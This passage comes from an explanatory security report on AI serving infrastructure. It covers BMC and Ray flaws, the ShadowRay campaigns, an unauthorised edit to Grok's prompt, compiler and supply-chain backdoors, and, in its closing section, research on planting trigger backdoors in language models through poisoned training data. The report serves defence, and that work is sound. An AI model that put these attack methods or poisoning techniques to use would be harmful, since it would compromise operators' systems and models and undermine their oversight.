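Lava looked only at the public internet. Moore, who founded the security company runZero, also examined an anonymised sample of company inventories. His slides compare 125,430 management devices on the internet with 130,448 inside companies, nearly all of them BMCs.

| Share of devices | Public internet | Inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Open to an intruder with no credential, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
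| The same, after adding the flaws Moore found | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Returned a password-derived value | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The first two rows count the same devices, first using only the flaws that were already public and then adding those Moore discovered, so the difference between them does not show a worsening over time. A caption on the slide labels both pairs "externally", but the table above it shows that the second pair is internal.

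Part of the gap between the internet and company networks in the second row comes from how the devices were counted. About 22% of the devices that answered Moore's internet scan appeared to be decoys, which researchers set up to attract intruders. Moore included them in the total but did not test them. Excluding them raises the internet figure from 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as the figure for company networks.

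A second set of slides, from Moore's *Lights Out* talk at the DEF CON conference, gives different figures, rising from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. These figures include default and weak passwords, which may explain the higher starting points but doesn't explain the lower final internet figure. The percentages are therefore best treated as accurate to within a few points.

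TechSpot reported that as many as 75,000 internet-facing BMCs still had the 2013 login flaw. Moore's slides give 23,288 or 24,129 devices that returned a password-derived value, depending on the slide. Lava's separate count of 24,650 is close to Moore's, so the lower figures look more reliable.

For an operator, the internal 47.4% is probably the most important number in the study. A firewall does not solve the problem, although Lava's findings might suggest that it does, because an intruder can get behind it another way, as Colonial Pipeline's did through an old VPN profile. If the office network can reach the BMCs, nearly half of them may give that intruder a value for testing password guesses. Moore's company sells software for finding such devices, and his sample was not random, so the share at any particular AI operator could be much higher or lower.

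### Flaws in the firmware itself

Strong passwords and closed ports protect the login, but they protect less against mistakes in the BMC's software. Three pieces of work suggest that such mistakes are common.

Two NVIDIA researchers presented the earliest study, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, in 2023. It describes how NVIDIA's security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. Working from a copy of the installed firmware, without source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working attacks to test how serious they were. The 2013 login flaw was still there. The team also found undocumented commands that let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running program, a clear case of what MITRE calls hidden functionality. From the BMC, the researchers could take over the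 server's operating system without any of its passwords.

NVIDIA uses baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in its own AI servers, including the DGX H100, so it had reason to examine their security. NVIDIA reports that AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. The firmware lacked several memory protections that are standard in modern operating systems, which made the attacks easier to build.

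The second case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that lets an attacker bypass the login remotely. GCVE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) lists its severity as 10.0 out of 10 on the current scale and 9.8 on the previous one. AMI disclosed it on 11 March 2025. On 25 June, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

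BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* warns that attackers who use this flaw could permanently disable motherboard components, force a server into endless restarts that its owner cannot stop, or damage it with excess voltage. The public record confirms that attackers have used the flaw but does not describe what they did, so permanent damage has at most been demonstrated, not reported in an actual attack.

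It would still be a bad outcome for an AI service. If an intruder disabled all 500 boards at one site of the hypothetical service, and a technician needed half an hour to repair each, the repairs would take 250 hours of work. That is more than a week for a team of five, assuming they had the right tools and every board could be saved. Buying servers from two makers might not limit the damage, because both may use AMI's firmware. GCVE also lists NetApp storage equipment among the affected products, so the flaw could affect the model store too.

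This flaw is in Redfish, the newer standard that suppliers recommend in place of IPMI. Redfish does not have the 2013 login flaw, but operators that switch to it still have to keep their BMCs on an isolated network and install updates.

The third piece of work is Moore's own audit, in which he used AI models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 suppliers between 1 July and 2 August 2026. The models unpacked and read the code and suggested possible flaws, which he then tried to disprove, first in simulation and then, in some cases, on real servers. The audit confirmed 123 findings, of which he rated nine critical and 14 high. It also produced write-ups of 396 failed experiments.

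Results varied when Moore gave eight models the same HPE firmware, for which he was tracking twelve issues. All eight found the same six issues, but only one model found each of two others. Some models also overstated their findings, so Moore rated the severity by hand.

Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, so good passwords still help, but attackers can exploit four sequences of flaws in three suppliers' software without one. Suppliers were still preparing fixes when Moore gave his talks, and runZero promises in *Lights Out BMC Research* to publish details of each flaw as the disclosure periods end. Operators should therefore expect a series of BMC updates. They should also assume that other people can now do similar work in a month, including people who won't report the flaws to suppliers.

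### Power strips, batteries, consoles and cooling

An intruder can also stop a server without using its BMC, because much of the equipment around the server accepts commands over a network. Equipment further from the rack tends to serve more machines.

A power strip with remotely switched outlets normally feeds one rack. GPU servers usually have several power supplies fed from at least two strips, so an intruder would have to switch off more than one. If two strips feed a rack of eight servers in the hypothetical service, the pair has a reach of 0.8%. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which provides battery power when the mains fails, may feed a row of racks or a whole hall.

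A serial console server connects by cable to the maintenance ports of many routers, switches and servers, so that engineers can still give them commands when the network is down. Each device should require its own password. But engineers sometimes forget to log out, and the next person to connect takes over the open session. If the console server is connected to a site's main switches, that person could cut off every server there.

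Moore's internet scan found 6,345 serial console servers and 875 of these power strips, generally called power distribution units. His firmware audit confirmed eleven findings in products from Lantronix, a console server maker, and nine in products from Eaton, a power equipment maker. He also found that a leftover demonstration password in the management card for APC's power equipment still works under certain conditions. Every unit in one Eaton product line had the same private key, so anyone who extracts it from one unit can impersonate the others. runZero also lists Raritan power equipment as affected.

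The evidence on cooling is thinner. Moore's count of device types has no entry for cooling controllers, or for UPS units as such.

A rough calculation still gives some reason for concern about cooling. In a hall with 5,000 cubic metres of air, 500 servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would release 5 megawatts of heat. Warming that air by one degree Celsius takes about 6 megajoules, so with the cooling off, it would warm by a degree every 1.2 seconds if only the air absorbed the heat. Metal, concrete and any cooling water also absorb heat and would slow the warming considerably, but staff would still probably have only minutes before the servers began to shut themselves off. An intruder who can stop the pumps or fans may therefore have a reach of 50% in the hypothetical service.

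A few minutes may not be enough time for someone to notice a command that stops the fans or pumps, log in and undo it. A safer design has a local control, wired directly to the equipment, that keeps the fans and pumps running above a set temperature regardless of network commands. The drawback is that engineers have to stop a pump in person when it needs repair.

Power strips are simpler to secure. For racks in a building with staff on site, the operator can buy strips that measure power but cannot switch it. The BMC can already restart a server, so remote switching at the outlet is mainly useful when the BMC itself has frozen, since only a loss of mains power stops a BMC. Without remote switching, staff occasionally have to go to the rack and disconnect the power by hand.

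### The fixes in order

The steps below start with those that protect the most equipment for the least work. Moore's list starts with turning off IPMI, but blocking outside access comes first here because it also protects devices on which IPMI cannot be turned off.

1. Block access from the internet. The operator closes IPMI's port (UDP 623) and the BMC web pages at the edge of its network, and makes administrators connect through a VPN or a jump host, a guarded computer that is the only way in. Cloudflare keeps its management networks reachable only from within each data centre and sends administrators through jump hosts. The firewall change may take an afternoon. The lasting cost is dependence on the jump host, because if it fails during an outage, nobody can reach the BMCs. The operator therefore needs a second guarded route and should test it.

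2. Turn off IPMI over the network and use Redfish. This removes the 2013 flaw, which no password policy can do. Old monitoring scripts may stop working, and some older servers have no Redfish. Where IPMI has to stay, the operator should disable version 1.5, blank usernames and every mode that skips the password check. Moore found 7,614 internet-facing devices that still accepted a login with no username.

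3. Replace the factory username and password. Each BMC gets a random password of at least 16 characters, within IPMI's limit of 20. Moore also recommends a random username, because the caller has to name an account before the BMC returns anything useful. Nobody can remember 1,000 of these, so the operator needs a password store. That store becomes a valuable target, and it has to stay available when the rest of the service is down.

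4. Give each BMC its own port and separate the BMCs from one another. A dedicated port takes the BMC off the server's public network. Separation, usually by means of virtual networks that the switch keeps apart, stops an intruder on one BMC from attacking the next. With 48-port switches, the hypothetical service would need 11 at each site, plus 1,000 cables and the labour to fit them. It is far cheaper to do this when installing the servers than to do it later.

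5. Update the firmware. An interrupted update can leave a BMC dead, so the operator should try each update on a few machines first and then proceed in batches. The work never ends, and some old models no longer receive updates at all.

6. Restrict the channel between the server and its own BMC. Software with full control of a server can often change the BMC's settings without a BMC password. A company that rents out whole servers gives every customer that level of control and should move this step near the top. Closing the channel disables update and monitoring tools that run on the server, which may be why Cloudflare limits which programs can use it instead of closing it entirely.

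7. Apply the same rules to power, console and cooling equipment. These devices often have fewer security settings than BMCs, so isolation has to do more of the work. The building's maintenance contractors will also need a guarded route in, and they may charge more for visits that they used to make remotely.

### Who is responsible for factory passwords

The third fix would be less urgent if servers shipped with stronger passwords. When Lava reported its findings, Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible with current GPUs. According to Help Net Security, the company repeated its advice that customers change the password during setup and isolate their management networks. It also agreed to review the password format for future hardware, including longer passwords or a wider set of characters. Techzine reports that HPE sent Lava only an automated acknowledgement.

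The suppliers have a reasonable case, since only the operator knows where it has connected a BMC, and a factory password is a small risk if nobody outside the building can try it. Suppliers have also told customers for years to change it. California's law on connected devices, which prompted Supermicro to switch to individual passwords, accepts either a unique factory password or a requirement that the buyer set a new one before first use.

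Operators can reply that their machine came with its own password on a label, and that they had no reason to suspect a GPU server could guess it in an hour. The supplier chose the password format and knew about the 2013 flaw. It could have added six letters at almost no cost, which would have raised the search time from an hour to 35,000 years, as the table of passwords shows.

Advice to change the password doesn't seem to work well enough. Moore found 694 HPE servers in use with their factory passwords, spread over 84 organisations. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for their model, so someone had kept the software up to date but hadn't changed the password. Blade servers, which slot into a shared enclosure, made up 490 of the 694, and their owners had set them up through the enclosure without configuring each BMC. The true number of servers with factory passwords is probably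 higher, because Moore searched only for passwords made entirely of digits.

The supplier is better placed to protect future servers, since one change at the factory covers every unit it sells. Forcing a new password at first login would protect them further, though it would annoy customers who use automated tools to install thousands of servers. Neither change helps servers already in racks, which only the operator can protect. When buying new servers, the operator can require in the contract a minimum length for factory passwords, IPMI turned off on delivery, and a named party who must change every password before the servers go into service.

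## Securing the software that schedules and serves the model

A server with a well-guarded BMC still runs whatever its scheduler sends it. In the hypothetical 1,000-server service, the scheduler, the inference server, the model store and the configuration database control what the servers do. These programs all take commands over a network, and an intruder who can send those commands doesn't need to log in to any server's operating system.

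### Four programs that take commands

A scheduler accepts jobs, each consisting of a command and a request for resources, such as eight GPUs. The scheduler picks a server with those resources free, and a worker program already running there carries out the command. Anyone who can submit a job can therefore run programs on the servers, and many schedulers also let them cancel other people's jobs.

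Many inference servers, the programs that run the model and answer users, also accept commands to load a model, unload it or change how many copies run. If the operator leaves these commands open to the network that carries users' requests, a stranger can unload the model from a healthy machine.

The model store often keeps a label, such as "current", that points to the version in use. An intruder can disable the service without deleting any files by moving this label to a damaged version, which each inference server will load when it next restarts.

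The configuration database holds the assistant's standing instructions (its system prompt), content filters, length limits and similar settings. Serving programs may reread it every few seconds. An intruder can silence the assistant by setting the maximum answer length to zero, or change its answers by rewriting the instructions. If both sites read the same database, either edit affects the whole service.

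### The dispute over Ray's missing login

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that runs Python programs across many machines. Operators use it to train models and, through its Ray Serve component, to serve them to users. Each Ray cluster has a web dashboard, normally on port 8265, with an interface for submitting jobs. Before version 2.52.0, that interface had no login.

Three groups of researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. One of the flaws, the missing login, is CVE-2023-48022, but Bishop Fox (2023), one of the three groups, at first swapped that number with another flaw's. SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges* still has the swapped number, so an operator searching old articles may find the wrong description.

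Anyscale fixed the other four flaws but disputed this one. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. In its view, anyone who can reach the dashboard is meant to be able to run code, so the missing login gives them no extra power. Anyscale said protection has to come from the network around the cluster, and worried that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect that network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as one layer of defence in depth.

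The researchers replied that people expose Ray anyway. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, many ready-made setup files made the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network connections, and an official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged the same setting. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know the job interface existed. The dispute also made the problem harder to find, because many scanning tools ignore CVEs tagged "disputed". The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, still has that tag.

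Anyscale was right that a login can't replace a firewall, and a correctly configured firewall would have stopped the attacks that Oligo Security later documented. But Anyscale's argument holds only if every program and person inside the network is trustworthy, which few operators could guarantee.

### The first ShadowRay campaign, 2023 to 2024

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, named both the flaw and the attacks that used it ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. The earliest trace was a remote command session opened on 5 September 2023, before the researchers' reports became public.

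The attackers found clusters by sending out a job that did nothing except look up an internet address they were monitoring. If a cluster ran the job, the lookup revealed the cluster's address and showed that it accepted jobs from outsiders.

Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most were running cryptocurrency miners or giving the attackers a remote command line. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool. The intruders copied files of scrambled passwords, and the machines also exposed database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

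The company valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars. It quoted rents of up to $858,480 a year for one GPU machine, and at that price fewer than 1,200 machines would account for the total. The total does not measure the victims' losses.

### ShadowRay 2.0 and the count of 230,000

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo Security discovered in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers again used jobs that called back to them. After gaining control of a cluster, they proceeded roughly as follows:

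1. They asked Ray for a list of every working machine in the cluster and sent a job to each one. Ray's own scheduling did the work of spreading the malicious program.
2. They measured the available processors and claimed about 60% of them, to leave enough capacity that the owner might not notice.
3. They started miners under names that looked like ordinary system programs. On one cluster the miner held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle.
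4. They set each machine to fetch new instructions from a public code-hosting site every 15 minutes.
5. They used the captured clusters to search for more.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers were using GitHub instead. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. One cluster they captured had more than a thousand machines. Another victim's shared drive held a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets.

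The article also reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed to the internet. This count comes from Shodan, the search engine that Lava used to count BMCs, and Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that it includes some decoys. They confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or compromised and did not give its size. Elsewhere, the article gives the count as "over 200,000". A caption calls this a tenfold increase, which implies an earlier count of about 20,000, but the text puts the earlier count at a few thousand.

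The caption also describes the results as dashboards. A cluster normally has one dashboard however many machines it contains, so the count could understate the number of machines even while decoys inflate it. The safest reading is that a search engine found about 200,000 internet addresses that appeared to be running Ray. This figure is not a count of victims, and nobody has published a reliable count of them.

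### What the intruders could have switched off

Most of the intruders wanted computing power, so they had a reason to keep the clusters running. However, their scripts killed rival miners and any other process using more than 25% of a processor, which would include a busy inference server. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often ended legitimate work this way, but do not name any service that went down.

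Mining could also have caused a shortage without shutting anything down. If miners took 60% of the capacity at both sites of the hypothetical service, the equivalent of 400 servers would remain. A service that needed 400 would run almost normally, but if it needed 800, half its users would wait or get errors.

An intruder who wanted an outage could have done much more with the same access. Not every victim had all the items below, and the effect of each item depends on its permissions.

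| What the intruders could reach | What they could have stopped or altered |
|---|---|
| Ray's job interface | Every job on the cluster, including the inference servers |
| Administrator access to Kubernetes | Everything that Kubernetes cluster runs |
| Database passwords | Any service that needs the database, by deleting or encrypting it |
| Keys for a model-sharing site | The model itself, by replacing the files that other machines download |
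| Keys for a paid AI service | Features that depend on that service, by using up the owner's credit |

A later flaw made the attack in the first row easier. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, Ray blocked web browsers from sending commands that add or change things, but not the command that deletes them. In version 2.53.0 and earlier, a malicious web page could therefore delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve if the browser could reach the dashboard. This is an example of the alternate-path weakness on MITRE's list. Its severity score is only 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attack is hard to carry out and exposes no data. The separate availability rating, which is "high", is more relevant to an operator mainly worried about outages.

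### An attack from inside the trusted network

CVE-2025-62593 is the best evidence against relying on the network alone, because attackers could use it when the operator had exposed nothing to the internet. Ray's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces, explains the attack on a developer who has Ray running on a work computer:

1. The developer visits a malicious website, or an ordinary one that shows a malicious advertisement. The browser runs the page's code.
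2. The attacker changes the site's entry in the internet's address book, so that its name now points to the developer's own machine. This trick is called DNS rebinding. The browser believes that it is still talking to the website and lets the page's code send requests to Ray.
3. Ray tries to reject browsers by checking whether the request carries a browser's usual label, which starts with "Mozilla". Firefox and Safari allow the page to change that label. Chrome did not, because of a bug.
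4. Ray accepts the job and runs the attacker's commands.

The same method works against a Ray cluster elsewhere on a private company network, with the employee's browser relaying the requests. A perimeter firewall doesn't help, since the harmful requests start inside the network.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and the advisory appeared on 26 November 2025. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. The listing confirms that someone used the flaw, but CISA does not publish details of attacks, such as how often they happened or against whom. The catalogue gives ransomware use as "unknown".

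Anyscale responded in *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV what you need to know*, warning that a dashboard listening on every network interface is open to any other device on the office or home network. It said attackers had exploited the flaw from within such networks. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2025-48198*, puts the number of vulnerable installations at about 2,100 but doesn't explain the count. An internet scan would miss most developers' computers, so the true number could be far higher.

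### What changed in later versions

Anyscale kept its promise to add authentication, but slowly. The table lists the main changes from Anyscale's posts, Ray's documentation and the vulnerability databases.

| Ray version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.8.1 | Fixes the other flaws from 2023, still without a login |
| 2.52.0 | Adds an optional token and fixes the browser attack |
| 2.55.0 | Can use Kubernetes' own system of roles and permissions |
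| 2.59 | Turns the token on by default for clusters on a single machine |
| 2.61 | Turns the token on by default for all clusters |

Operators could easily have misunderstood the 2.52.0 change. Anyscale's *Ray security token based authentication* called the feature "opt-out", which suggests that it was on by default, but it was off. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* treated that default as a new flaw and scored it 9.3 out of 10. Less than a week later the CVE programme withdrew the entry, repeating the outcome of the original dispute. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the entry was withdrawn because the default did not count as a vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the existing CVE from 2023.

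Even in version 2.59, according to Ray's documentation, someone who starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token sees a warning, but the cluster still starts unprotected.

### Grok's altered instructions, 2025

The published accounts of ShadowRay do not show that an intruder changed what an assistant told its users, but someone did make such a change at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok publicly replied to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

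The only explanation came from the operator, xAI. It said in a statement on X that week that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The statement did not name the person. In February 2025, after users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, an xAI executive had likewise blamed an employee who changed the prompt without approval.

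If xAI's account is correct, the company required review but had no mechanism to stop employees from skipping it. The servers stayed up throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether Grok was answering would have found nothing wrong. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch its answers around the clock.

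### The order of work

1. Remove public exposure. The operator makes each dashboard and management interface listen only on an internal address and blocks it at the firewall. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available* describes a free program that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. A result of "OK" is not conclusive, because a firewall may forward a different outside port to Ray. A warning shows only that something answered, which might be another program or one that does ask for a login. This step comes first because it takes little time and would have blocked both ShadowRay campaigns.

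2. Require authentication inside the network too. For Ray this means version 2.52.0 at the very least, with the token switched on for every machine. Ray's *Token Authentication* describes a single fixed token that covers the dashboard and the other control services. Every machine and every user of a cluster holds the same secret, so one careless user can expose it, and replacing it means updating all of them. Each site should have its own token, so that a stolen one cannot stop both.

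3. Separate the right to read from the right to change. An engineer who wants to see whether a job has finished has no need to cancel it. Bishop Fox complained in 2023 that Ray could not give anyone read-only access to the dashboard, as SC Media reported. An operator can now use Kubernetes permissions with Ray 2.55.0 or later, or put a proxy in front of the dashboard that passes on requests to read and rejects the rest. Some vendors package such controls. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices*, for example, describes a version of Ray with isolation, authentication and access rules already in place. Reading still needs a login, because the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used error messages in the job history to correct their own code.

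4. Require two people for changes to prompts and weights. Software has to enforce this, since a written rule can fail as it apparently did at xAI. One way is to let only a release program write to the configuration database and the model store, and to have that program refuse any change without approval from a second person. The operator then has to remove everyone's direct write access, including the database administrator's. The rule slows down urgent repairs. A reasonable exception is to let one person restore the last approved version, which limits the harm that person can do. The second and third steps have to come before this one, because someone who can run a job under the release program's account can skip the approval.

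5. Retire old interface versions. Good settings don't make up for abandoned software. The inference server TorchServe requires a token by default, but PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* carries a notice that the project no longer receives security fixes. An operator still using it should plan a replacement while the service is healthy. Old versions can also come back after the operator has removed them. Anyscale advises checking base images (the templates from which new machines start), files that fix a program to a particular version, and notebook environments that have been running for a long time. If one base image still contains Ray 2.51, every machine that starts from it will have the browser flaw again and no token to switch on.

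## Checking for backdoors planted in code and in the model

Logins, firewalls and approval rules restrict who can send commands to a program, but they don't help if someone has planted a backdoor in the program itself. Reviewers can look for one by reading the source code, the text that programmers write, but they won't find a backdoor that exists only in the executable, the file of machine instructions that the server runs. A compiler produces the executable from the source code, and few people can read the result.

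### How a compiler can hide a backdoor

Karger and Schell (1974) described this problem in *Multics Security Evaluation*, after a US Air Force study of Multics, an operating system with unusually strong security for its time. They considered where an attacker could hide a "trap door", their term for a backdoor. Anyone who reads the source code can see a trap door placed in it. A trap door in the executable is almost invisible, but it disappears the next time somebody compiles the program. A trap door in the compiler avoids both problems, because the compiler adds the malicious instructions each time it translates a sensitive part of the operating system. The Multics compiler could also translate its own source, so it could add the trap door to every new copy of itself.

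The two officers did not build this trap door. They thought it might require five times the figures in their cost table, which total 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time for all their attacks.

Karger and Schell did plant simpler backdoors. One opened only for a caller who supplied a particular 72-bit value. A random input had one chance in about 5 × 10^21 of triggering it, so ordinary testing would not have found it. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that Honeywell, which made Multics, unknowingly shipped another to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had left this one harmless, one instruction away from being usable. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

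Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, later built the compiler version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained the method, which has four steps:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that looks for the Unix login program. When the compiler translates that program, it adds a second password that opens any account.
2. Add more code that looks for the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result. This code has to carry a complete copy of itself.
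3. Compile the altered source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still puts both additions back whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Recompiling everything from clean source therefore does not remove the backdoor.

Thompson gave a harmless example of the same effect. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character to a compiler, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source code. After one compilation, the programmer can delete the number because the executable already contains it.

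### Building with a second compiler

Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect this attack in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it. In the simplest case, someone wants to check compiler A, whose maker built it by compiling A's source with A itself:

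1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A because T translates differently. But B should behave as A does, since both come from the same source.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and B translate the same source in the same way, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, C will lack them and the files will differ. T may be slow, and may even contain a backdoor, provided nothing in it affects this test. To avoid detection, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt both A and T in compatible ways.

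Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a large, widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. At first the files did not match. After a long search, he found a harmless cause. GCC's build process copied one library instead of rebuilding it, contrary to its documentation. Once he corrected this, the files matched bit for bit. The main practical difficulty is that a mismatch can take a lot of work to explain, as it did here. Timestamps and random choices during compilation can also cause false alarms.

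A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source. Someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is malicious.

### One altered tool in a Linux distribution

Tools other than compilers can also carry such a backdoor. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one in strip, a small program that removes unneeded labels from finished executables. The attack targets NixOS, a version of Linux whose builders compile everything starting from about 20 ready-made programs.

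The researchers altered only the copy of strip in that set. When the build process produced a new strip from clean source, the altered copy processed it and added the malicious code. The new strip then did the same to other programs. Of the 3,791 programs the researchers could run from the command line, all printed their test message except Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. Every package built successfully and no functional test failed.

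Checking with a second compiler would miss this attack if the tester used the same strip on both sides of the comparison. Reproducible builds, in which the same source and tools always produce an identical file, can miss it too. They let outsiders check the maker's copy by rebuilding the program, but outsiders who use the same altered strip get the same infected file. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) gives the same warning about verifiers who share a corrupted compiler. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) adds that very few independent verifiers exist, and that without them reproducible builds bring users no security benefit.

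Wheeler had anticipated the problem of other build tools. He proposed treating every tool that needs checking as part of "the compiler" and rebuilding the whole set on an unrelated system. This would expose the altered strip but take much more work. Another approach is to reduce the amount of software that must be trusted at the start. Malka and colleagues note that GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, has reduced its starter set to a few hundred bytes.

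Their attack assumes that someone can replace a program in the starter set, which is hard. They also tested it on only one distribution and made the added code easy to spot. A real attacker could leave most programs alone and wait years for the right target.

Few AI operators compile their own compilers, but they do choose the system image their servers start from. If all 1,000 servers in the hypothetical service start from one image, a backdoor in it could reach 100% of them. The operator can ask the supplier whether anyone independent has rebuilt the image, and with which tools.

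### Juniper's changed constant

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code contained a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it, and a changed constant that could let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

VPN encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which NIST had adopted as a standard. The generator has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of adding such points, so it is possible to multiply a point by a whole number. If the generator's secret state is s, it works roughly like this:

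- the output comes from sQ
- the next state comes from sP

If whoever chose the constants knows a number e for which P = eQ, they can recover sQ from the output by guessing a few missing bits, then multiply it by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, the result gives the next state and therefore every later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate e from P and Q. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, eight years before Juniper's announcement.

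Juniper had chosen its own Q and also fed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the first generator's output. Outside researchers later found that a programming error made the software skip the second generator. In 2012 an unknown party had replaced Juniper's Q with another value, presumably one for which they knew e. Changing this one constant let them take over an existing weakness without having to design a backdoor. The ease of that takeover is also an argument against building secret off-switches into hardware.

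The change went unnoticed for about three years. Both values of Q look like random digits, and the generator's output passes ordinary randomness tests with either. Comparing consecutive releases would have revealed the change, but a reviewer would still have had to ask why a supposedly fixed constant was different. A better rule is to refuse any cryptographic constant whose origin the supplier cannot explain.

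### XZ Utils and the slow logins

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most Linux distributions. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan earned enough trust to become one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes how the backdoor worked. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. A changed macro (a reusable piece of build instructions) made the build process link that code into the liblzma library. On some Linux systems, this library is loaded by the program that accepts SSH connections, the usual way to administer a server remotely. Anyone with a particular private key could then run commands on those systems without logging in. Jia Tan included the changed macro only in the release archives, so anyone reading the project's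 public code repository could not see how the malicious code got into the library.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software in March 2024 when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions, and few production servers had it.

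Freund's discovery shows that someone can detect a backdoor through its side effects even without knowing what to look for. But it is weak evidence that this kind of detection is reliable, because faster malicious code might have stayed hidden and most people would have ignored a half-second delay.

*Build Code is Still Code* proposes a more systematic defence called phase isolation, in which the step that compiles the library has no access to the test files. This would have blocked the XZ attack, though an attacker who expected it would look for another hiding place.

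The table compares three checks against the four backdoors.

| Backdoor | Reading the source | Rebuilding with the same tools | Rebuilding with unrelated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Altered strip | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it, if strip is one of the tools replaced |
| Juniper's constant | Shows the value but not its purpose | Misses it | Misses it |
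| XZ Utils | Could expose it, in the release archive | Exposes it only if the rebuild starts from the public repository | The same |

### Triggers and poisoned training data

A model's weights have no source code for an engineer to read. The nearest equivalents are the training program and the training data, much of which comes from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can add documents that teach the model to misbehave when it receives a chosen input, called a trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, just as they were unlikely to reveal the 72-bit trap door in Multics.

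Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents an attacker needs. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

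Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows how small a share of the training text those 250 documents made up, at about 1,680 tokens each. The figures for the two middle sizes are calculated from the study's numbers.

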